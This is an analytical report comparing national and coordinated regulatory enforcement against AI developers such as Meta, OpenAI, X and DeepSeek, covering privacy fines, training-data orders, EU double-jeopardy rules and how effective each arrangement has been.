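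Scott Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns of related problems in nuclear security, where adding guards can make a plant less safe. Each guard may shirk because others are on duty, one error may disable them all, or the plant's operators may take bigger risks because they feel secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Regulators differ from guards at a single plant because each regulator answers to its own public and can be blamed at home for doing nothing.

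One regulator's action can also encourage others. The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* reports that some scholars find stronger public oversight leads investors to bring more lawsuits in American securities law. The Dutch authority used earlier decisions to strengthen its case against Clearview. But Australia's regulator cited foreign proceedings when explaining why it would not pursue the company further.

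Whether a regulator joins in or holds back probably depends on whether the first case leaves its own residents unprotected. If Italy secures a fix that applies only in Italy, Spain has a reason to act, because its residents are still unprotected and the Italian decision makes the Spanish case cheaper. Spain has little reason to open a case if the fix is global. Waiting is harmful when no one has acted yet and each authority hopes another will pay for the first investigation.

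In an earlier article, Brewster describes the United States as reluctant to enforce its bribery law alone. Congress passed the law in 1977, but American officials stepped up enforcement only after a 1997 international convention committed other countries to similar rules. American companies had complained that they were at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. A government with a large AI industry may hesitate to act against a developer for the same reason if it expects foreign competitors to escape similar orders.

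### Learning from different remedies

When countries try different remedies, all of them can learn which one works. South Korea negotiated with DeepSeek, Italy banned it, and Greece ordered it to appoint a representative. A single authority would have had to choose one approach, and nobody would have seen the results of the others.

Brewster recounts that Kevin Davis, Guillermo Jorge and Maíra Machado have made this argument about bribery law. They object that American prosecutors impose heavy corporate penalties even in cases with little connection to the United States, which leaves other countries less room to develop their own methods. Joint settlements may make this worse, because governments have changed their laws to fit the American model. Brewster accepts that their rules have converged but considers joint settlements better than leaving everything to the United States, since other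 governments at least help decide the outcome.

Countries are hard to compare because they rarely differ in only one way, as the comparison of South Korea and Italy showed. Much of the evidence is also invisible. Davis (2018), in *Multijurisdictional Enforcement Games*, points out that outsiders usually see a company's misconduct and a regulator's work only when they end in a formal sanction. The record would omit a quiet warning that led a developer to change its product, or a case that an authority dropped because another had opened one.

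When countries try different remedies and one fails, that country's residents bear the harm while others can learn from it. A single worldwide remedy could also have failed, so those residents might have been no better off under one. But regulators can learn from one another only if they publish what they ordered and check whether it worked.

### Duplicated work and contradictory orders

Ten authorities examining the same chatbot may each ask similar questions. The developer's few privacy specialists then spend their time answering them instead of fixing problems, and each authority spends money gathering facts that another already has. OpenAI complained of this burden in 2023, and campaigners said that the Dutch investigation of Clearview had found nothing new.

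Some duplication is useful, because one investigator may notice what another missed. Brewster expects cooperation between governments to produce more and better evidence of bribery, partly because each can obtain documents and witnesses in its own territory. The benefit is smaller for a chatbot, which usually works much the same wherever an investigator tests it, though internal documents can still be easier to get in one country than in another. Authorities can remove much of the waste without giving one regulator a veto if they share the facts and keep their separate powers to decide, as the Canadian commissioners did with Clearview.

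Contradictory orders are a more serious problem than orders that differ only in strictness, which a developer can usually satisfy by following the strictest. If one country requires the developer to delete all chatbot conversations after 30 days and another requires it to keep them for a year, no global fix can satisfy both. The developer has to make local fixes or leave a market, however high the penalties are.

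In the 1980s, American competition authorities pursued leading European companies for conduct that European regulators viewed more leniently. European governments responded with blocking statutes, which obstruct the enforcement of foreign law, and with court orders to stop foreign lawsuits. The two sides eventually negotiated an agreement in 1991 that let either ask the other to act against anti-competitive conduct in the other's territory. A further agreement in 1998 set out when one side should defer to the other.

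The orders against Clearview and DeepSeek differed more in strictness than in direction. Orders about political speech are more likely to conflict, because one government may demand that a chatbot remove an answer that another considers protected. Local fixes are a sensible compromise in these cases because they let each country apply its own rule at home.

### Can several authorities punish the same act?

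Separate actions by independent countries generally add up. Brewster notes that double jeopardy, the rule against punishing someone twice for one offence, does not apply across sovereign states. A company can therefore face charges in several countries for one bribery scheme. Bu (2022), in *Multijurisdictional Prosecution of Multinational Corporations*, considers existing law insufficient to deal with this problem.

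The EU does have such a rule. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people from a second criminal case over an offence for which a court or authority in the EU has finally convicted or acquitted them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarises two judgments of March 2022 that explain how far the rule goes. Both concerned competition law, but the court said the test for "the same offence" is the same throughout EU law. The test is whether the material facts are identical, so a second authority cannot avoid the rule just by calling the offence something else.

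In *bpost*, a Belgian postal company had received a fine of €2.3 million from the postal regulator over its discounts, and then one of almost €37.4 million from the competition authority over the same discounts. A court had meanwhile annulled the smaller fine because the discounts did not discriminate between customers. The Court of Justice held that authorities may still punish the same facts under two different laws, provided that:

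- clear rules make the double case, and coordination between the authorities, predictable
- the authorities coordinate sufficiently and act within a short time of each other
- the total penalty fits the seriousness of the offence

These conditions could matter for Grok, because the Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and the Paris prosecutor are applying different laws to overlapping facts. If one reaches a final decision, the others may have to show that they coordinated their work. A weak first case could then hinder a stronger second one, because the rule also protects a company that has been finally acquitted. The annulment of OpenAI's Italian fine probably doesn't have this effect, since the court in Rome never decided whether the company had broken the law.

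The other judgment, *Nordzucker*, concerned two countries applying the same law. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then sought to fine the company as well. The court allowed this as long as the German decision had not already punished the effects in Austria.

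By that reasoning, the national fines against Clearview look defensible, because each authority dealt with people on its own territory. Dividing an offence by territory is harder with AI training, because a developer trains a model once, on data from many countries, and the French and Italian shares of the offence may consist of the same acts. If France's decision had already penalised the harm to all Europeans, Italy could have trouble adding its own fine.

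Separate fines can also be disproportionate in total even when each is lawful. Each GDPR authority calculates its 4 percent limit from the same worldwide turnover, so if a large developer has no lead authority, 30 countries could in theory fine it a combined 120 percent of a year's turnover.

The usual defence of separate penalties from many countries is that each country punishes the harm to its own people, so a company should pay more if its product harms people in 30 countries than if it harms people in only one. This argument is persuasive if each fine reflects local harm, but it fails if every authority sets its fine as though it were the only one punishing the company.

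American prosecutors deal with this problem by crediting, which means deducting what a company pays other authorities from its penalty. In 2022 the Swiss technology company ABB agreed to a $315 million penalty from the Department of Justice for bribes in South Africa. The department deducted $157.5 million for South Africa, $11 million each for Switzerland and Germany, and $63 million for another American agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which left $72.5 million for itself. Crediting also makes companies more willing to report their own misconduct, because a confession in one country is less likely to bring a full penalty in each of the others.

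In the compliance model, crediting can remove a developer's reason to comply. Suppose that a global fix costs 8 and three countries can each fine a developer 4 if it has no cheaper option. The fines total 12, so the developer makes the fix. If each authority deducts what the others have collected, the developer pays only 4 in total and has no reason to make it. Authorities that give credit therefore need to agree on a total high enough for the whole harm, as they did with ABB, instead of treating one country's fine as the limit.

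When regulators deduct other countries' fines from their own, they should count only what the company has paid. If the Dutch authority had deducted the Italian, Greek and French fines from Clearview's penalty, it would have rewarded the company for ignoring them.

### Small markets

Bradford's condition of market size works against a small country acting alone. If leaving costs a developer 0.3 and a local fix costs 1, the developer leaves. Residents lose the product, and they are no safer if the harm comes from what foreign users do with it. A fine does little unless the developer has assets in the country or plans to come back.

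Small countries can still get remedies that cost the developer little, as Greece did when DeepSeek appointed an EU representative. If complying with a broad order would cost the developer more than leaving the market, a country with little market power may do better with a precise order that costs less than leaving.

A small market can also decide the outcome when larger ones have already acted. In the example with three countries, C contributed only 2 of the total 9, but without it the developer would not have made the global fix. This gives small countries a reason to act soon after large ones, while the developer is still deciding. It also gives them a reason to refuse a cheap local fix if their residents need a global one, although a regulator may struggle to explain at home why it turned down immediate protection.

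## Do coordinated cases end better?

Coordinated cases have protected people in more countries at once than most national cases, but they have not been consistently faster, and companies have paid very little of the fines. The main examples are the cases against Meta and X that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has run as lead authority, and a joint Canadian investigation of ChatGPT.

### Ireland and Meta's AI training

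In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults across Europe. The regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. The timing was favourable because it is much easier to leave a post out of a training run than to remove what a model has learned from it.

In September, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on questions that every European authority would face. The board's Opinion 28/2024, issued that December, covers when a trained model still counts as personal data, when a developer can rely on legitimate interests, and what follows if it trained a model unlawfully. The board gave authorities criteria for judging each case but did not approve or reject Meta's plan.

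Meta then revised the plan, and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) made recommendations after hearing from the other authorities. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the resulting changes. Meta gave users longer notice, made its objection form easier to use, and ensured that the form worked inside the apps and in every European country. It also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and to filter the model's answers. Training began on 27 May 2025, fourteen months after Meta first described the plan. The DPC required a report by October on how well the safeguards were working.

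Meta still trains on the public posts of every adult who does not object. The DPC made it easier to object, but did not make Meta ask for consent. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore goes too far in saying that the terms on which Meta resumed training "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

Meta had a lead authority but still faced other challenges, including two in Germany that did not delay its AI training. Hamburg's authority opened a hearing procedure after the DPC's statement, according to ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*. A German consumer organisation also asked a court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused four days before training began, according to Revera's *Meta Begins Using EU Users’ Public Data for AI Training*.

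### Brazil acts alone

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, dealt with Meta over much the same plan that summer. Meta's new Brazilian privacy policy took effect on 26 June 2024, and on 2 July the ANPD ordered the company to stop using personal data for AI training. The penalty for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. That was about $9,000, a trivial sum for Meta.

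The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Public posts can reveal a person's politics, religion or sexuality, which Brazilian law protects more strictly than other data. People who had shared pictures with friends and family years earlier could not have expected Meta to train a model on them. The ANPD also noted that Meta had notified Europeans by email and in its apps, while Brazilians would have learned of the change only by looking at the privacy policy, and needed eight steps to reach the objection form.

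Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider and offered safeguards, but the authority upheld the suspension on 10 July because Meta had not said when it would introduce them. Meanwhile, Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Brazil was WhatsApp's second-largest market, so Meta had a reason to settle quickly.

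The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training, to give users and non-users a simpler way to object, and to replace identifying details in the data with codes. Meta still could not use data from anyone under 18. This matched Europe, where Meta's plan had covered only adults from the start.

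Brazil, acting alone, therefore won terms similar to Europe's in far less time. It may have been quick partly because Meta had already built notices and an objection form for Europeans and could extend them to Brazil with little work. But the ANPD left more questions open than Europe did. It postponed deciding whether legitimate interests can justify AI training, and its decision did not make clear what would happen to any data Meta had used before the suspension.

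### Ireland and Grok's training data

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was much more forceful with X. On 8 August 2024 it made an urgent application to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. No lead authority had taken such a step before. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the data, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The case ended on 4 September, when X made that commitment permanent.

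X's permanent promise covered only data it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, which it had to delete and not use again, The Journal reported from the court. X had therefore had the data for about three months before the regulator went to court. In spring 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The court case had evidently not settled whether X could train on European posts in general.

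A related problem arose in November 2026 with Grok Bot, X's AI agent. The DPC asked X to stop training models on information the agent had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to a POLITICO report relayed in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

Other companies had similar plans. If Anna lets an AI agent read her email, the agent also reads Ben's messages to her, and Ben may not know that it exists. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages obtained this way. The DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a breach of the GDPR but does not name the companies. This result covered all of Europe and was reached within weeks, apparently without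 a formal decision. But outsiders can hardly check whether the companies have kept their promises without knowing which companies they are.

### Is a single lead authority too slow or too lenient?

Critics of the one-stop shop often cite the DPC's case over Google's location data. Consumer groups complained in 2018 that Google was manipulating people into letting it track them. The DPC opened its inquiry in 2020, fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026, and gave it six months to make its processing lawful. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer group BEUC, said acting late can do as much damage as not acting. In *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, Rudl (2026) calls Ireland a bottleneck and recalls years of complaints that the DPC drags out cases and decides them in the companies' favour.

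Rudl also points to Ireland's financial interest. Three companies, probably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, reportedly pay almost half of the country's corporate tax. This gives the Irish state a motive for leniency but is not evidence that the regulator has been lenient in any particular case. It does show a risk of the one-stop shop, since the country that hosts a company may depend on that company more than any other country does.

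The Data Protection Commission's main defence is that it prevents harm before products reach the market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new AI products with the regulator before they start processing data. The Meta case shows that this can work. But such talks produce no public ruling that other companies must take into account, and they depend on a company's willingness to bring its plans to the regulator.

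The DPC can also point to its fines, though they are weaker evidence of strict enforcement than they seem. It has imposed eight of the ten largest fines under the GDPR, and its total at the start of 2026 was almost four times that of France, in second place, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. But many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so even a fairly lenient regulator there would probably impose the largest fines.

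Limited resources and a heavy caseload also help explain the DPC's slowness. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million, about a fourteenth of the Google fine. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45 percent more than the year before, and issued final decisions in four large inquiries. If countries had enforced separately, other authorities could have shared the work on the largest companies.

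### €4.5 billion in fines, €20 million paid

Ireland has collected almost none of the money. The table uses figures that Foxe obtained under freedom of information law and reported in *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*.

| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
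| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | €530 million | €125,000 |

By September 2026 the DPC's fines had risen to about €4.5 billion in total, and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent of that, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it. If the company appeals, the DPC must wait for the outcome. Many of the appeals depend on a case that WhatsApp brought in the EU's courts. Google challenged its own fine in court in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

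Ireland's DPC considers none of its fines uncollectable. Unlike the authorities that fined Clearview, it can probably collect once the courts uphold the fines, because the companies it fined have offices and income in Ireland. Until then, the companies can still use the money, which weakens the deterrent.

Courts can also delay an order to change a product. In spring 2025, with the agreement of the other European authorities, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over its transfers of Europeans' data to China and ordered it to suspend them. But the High Court put the suspension order on hold that year and later asked the DPC to reassess it, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. The DPC was reconsidering the order at the end of June 2026. Italy's ban on DeepSeek, partly over the same concern about China, has stayed in force, but DeepSeek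 has not obeyed it, so the order with Europe-wide support has so far achieved no more than the national one.

Luxembourg's authority, the lead regulator for Amazon, had a similar setback in March 2026. A court largely upheld its findings of violations but annulled the €746 million fine because the authority had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the penalty was proportionate. Italy's fine against OpenAI was overturned days later because the wrong authority had imposed it. A lead authority can avoid that mistake, but it can still lose in court over the size of the penalty or the quality of its reasoning.

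### Canada's joint findings on ChatGPT

Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, five days after Italy's ban, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The commissioners of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it, as they had joined the earlier inquiry into Clearview. The four published their findings on 6 May 2026, more than three years later. By then OpenAI had retired the models they examined, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025.

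The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that the commissioners accepted developing a chatbot as a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. The company had taken text from social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and where some of the information concerns children.

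OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan commissioners rejected this, because sensitive information generally requires express consent and people who posted online could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on their words. They also required express consent for training on users' chats. Québec's regulator reached a similar result on different grounds, finding that OpenAI had not documented how it informed people or obtained consent where necessary, and that its default setting should have kept chats out of training.

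The investigation went into more technical detail than Italy's emergency order had. OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy in subjects such as mathematics and history, but not the general accuracy of their output about individuals. A person with a common name who asked for her data might learn only whether the name appeared in the training set. OpenAI could not remove a person's information from a trained model. It took the deletion measures it had described to Italy's Garante only if it could verify that the information belonged to the person who asked.

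The commissioners agreed on most of the facts but not on whether OpenAI had done enough to put things right.

| Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | New safeguards will greatly reduce the remaining risk |
| Québec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention | Its own rules on consent and on how long a company may keep data |
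| British Columbia | Unresolved | OpenAI cannot obtain the consent that provincial law requires |
| Alberta | Unresolved | Same as British Columbia |

The federal commissioner was flexible partly because he reasoned that people now know more about AI and so have different expectations of how companies use public posts. This argument is questionable because it could reward a company for releasing a product first and making the practice familiar. It also does little for people who wrote their posts before ChatGPT existed.

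British Columbia and Alberta take a far stricter position. If nobody can get valid consent from everyone whose words appear on the web, a developer cannot lawfully train a model on scraped personal information under those provinces' laws. But neither commissioner ordered OpenAI to withdraw its models, and both joined the others in monitoring whether it keeps its promises. So far, OpenAI has had to do no more under their findings than under the federal one. Alberta's finding may also be open to challenge, because a court there had ruled in Clearview's case that the province's limits on using public internet data violated freedom of expression.

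OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but told the commissioners that it had already made several changes. The most important is a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also introduced formal rules on how long it keeps data, and a web search that shows users the sources of an answer. It then accepted further commitments:

- A blog post in English and French about its privacy practices, published with the findings and promoted in the Canadian media
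- Within three months, a warning to people using ChatGPT without an account that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them
- Within six months, data exports that are easier to read, and proof that it no longer uses retired datasets to develop models
- Within six months, a test of measures to keep the names and birth dates of public figures' underage relatives out of answers
- Quarterly reports with evidence until it has met every commitment

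The blog post is a modest version of the information campaign that Italy had demanded. The filter matters much more. OpenAI applies it to the data behind ChatGPT's current models, so it probably protects people far beyond Canada. The investigation may have contributed to the filter, but so may the European cases and OpenAI's own plans. The web search is even weaker evidence of the regulators' influence, because OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to build it.

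Canada thus got one set of facts and one list of commitments, but the authorities reached different legal conclusions. This worked because the four authorities wanted compatible things. A company in OpenAI's position can satisfy the federal commissioner and keep operating while two provinces maintain that the product is unlawful. If either province issues an order, the litigation could split up again, as it did with Clearview.

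### What existing arrangements can compel

| Arrangement | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| European task force | Nothing | A decision by any of its members |
| GDPR cooperation under a lead authority | Answers to other authorities' requests; a binding ruling by the EDPB when they disagree | Payment while a company is appealing |
| New regulation on GDPR procedure | Deadlines for lead authorities from April 2027 | Faster courts, or a lead authority for a company with no EU establishment |
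| Joint statement by privacy authorities | Nothing | Any change by a company |
| Cooperation agreement | Usually only what the authorities have promised each other | A company's obedience abroad |
| Central supervision under the AI Act | Information from developers, changes to general-purpose models, fines | Payment by a company with no assets in the EU |

A task force can help authorities reach similar views, but the ChatGPT task force could not make any of its members finish a case. The GDPR's ordinary procedures are stronger. An authority must answer another's request for assistance within a month, and the DPC received 1,015 such requests in 2025. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection to its draft decision, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. In urgent cases, another authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

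The EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up this process. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the others a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The DPC took about six years to reach a final decision on Google's location data. Under the new rules, its draft would have been due within 27 months. The regulation would not have shortened the court case that followed.

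Joint statements are easier for regulators to agree on because they bind nobody, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring one. In early 2025 the DPC signed a declaration on AI with the authorities of Australia, South Korea, France and Britain, and privacy authorities have since issued a joint statement on AI-generated images. Developers can learn from such statements what many regulators expect, which may prevent some contradictory orders later.

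Cooperation agreements are more useful when several regulators already have cases against one company. The DPC signed one with Ireland's media regulator in late 2025, a few months before both became involved in the European cases over Grok's images. The agreement can help them share work and avoid conflicting demands, but it gives neither of them new power over X.

The AI Act goes furthest towards central control. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

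Unlike the GDPR's one-stop shop, this power does not depend on where the developer has its offices. DeepSeek therefore faces one supervisor under these rules, while every national privacy authority can still act against it under the GDPR. But the Commission would have as much trouble as Italy collecting a fine from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Central supervision isn't necessarily fast either, since the Commission's case over Grok's images was still undecided after ten months.

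### Speed, scope and durability

| Case | Who acted | Time to a result | Reach of the changes | How they have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training, Europe | Lead authority | 3 months to a pause, 14 to final terms | EU and its close neighbours | Training resumed on new terms |
| Meta's training, Brazil | One authority | 6 days to a suspension, 2 months to terms | Brazil | Suspension lifted in return for promises |
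| Grok's training | Lead authority, through a court | Same day as the court application | Data on European users from three months | Promise permanent, new inquiry in 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | One authority | 10 days to a ban, 4 more weeks to changes | Partly Europe-wide | Fine annulled; the case left the 2023 conditions alone |
| ChatGPT, Canada | Joint investigation | 37 months to findings | Filter probably worldwide, some notices local | Unresolved in three provinces, at least in part |

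The choice of legal tool seems to have affected speed more than the number of regulators did. Italy and Brazil used emergency orders and got results within weeks. Ireland was just as quick once it went to court over Grok. Full investigations took years whether one authority ran them, as with Google, or four did, as with OpenAI. A joint team also has to reconcile several laws before it can publish.

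A lead authority has a clear advantage in scope over a national one. Users in Spain and Poland both got Meta's new objection form without their own regulators having to open a case. But that advantage did not extend beyond Europe, and Brazil still had to act to get clearer notices for its own users. Canada's case may have had the widest effect because the filter changed how OpenAI prepares its training data, whereas notices and forms are easy to vary by country.

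Changes that companies agreed to make have generally lasted better than penalties they fought. Meta had a reason to keep its promises because it wanted to continue training, while TikTok, Google and Amazon could save hundreds of millions of euros by challenging their penalties in court. This pattern appears in both coordinated and uncoordinated enforcement. OpenAI changed ChatGPT for Italy and then got the fine annulled.

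These cases are not a fair test of coordination. The DPC leads only in cases against companies that have offices, staff and customers in Europe to protect. A single authority would have had as much trouble as several in collecting a fine from Clearview. In Canada, the same four commissioners worked together on both the Clearview and OpenAI investigations. OpenAI agreed to most of what they asked, while Clearview left the country and fought their orders in court. The commissioners cooperated in the same way both times, so the difference must lie mainly in the companies and the demands.

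The regulators also intervened at different stages. Ireland stopped Meta before training began, when the company could still change its plans fairly easily. Canada judged two OpenAI models that had been on the market for years. British Columbia and Alberta objected to the data OpenAI had used to build them, and OpenAI could not have resolved that objection with a notice or a form.

The evidence is also uneven. Much of what is known about the DPC's talks with companies comes from the DPC, which has an interest in presenting them as successful. A failed national case usually leaves a public court judgment or unpaid fine, but a company that ignores advice before a launch may leave no public record.

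Meta's training plan is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Ireland and Brazil both dealt with it in the same months. But the two cases were not independent, because Brazil measured Meta's conduct against what the company had already offered Europeans. The coordinated case in Europe may therefore have helped Brazil's separate case succeed.
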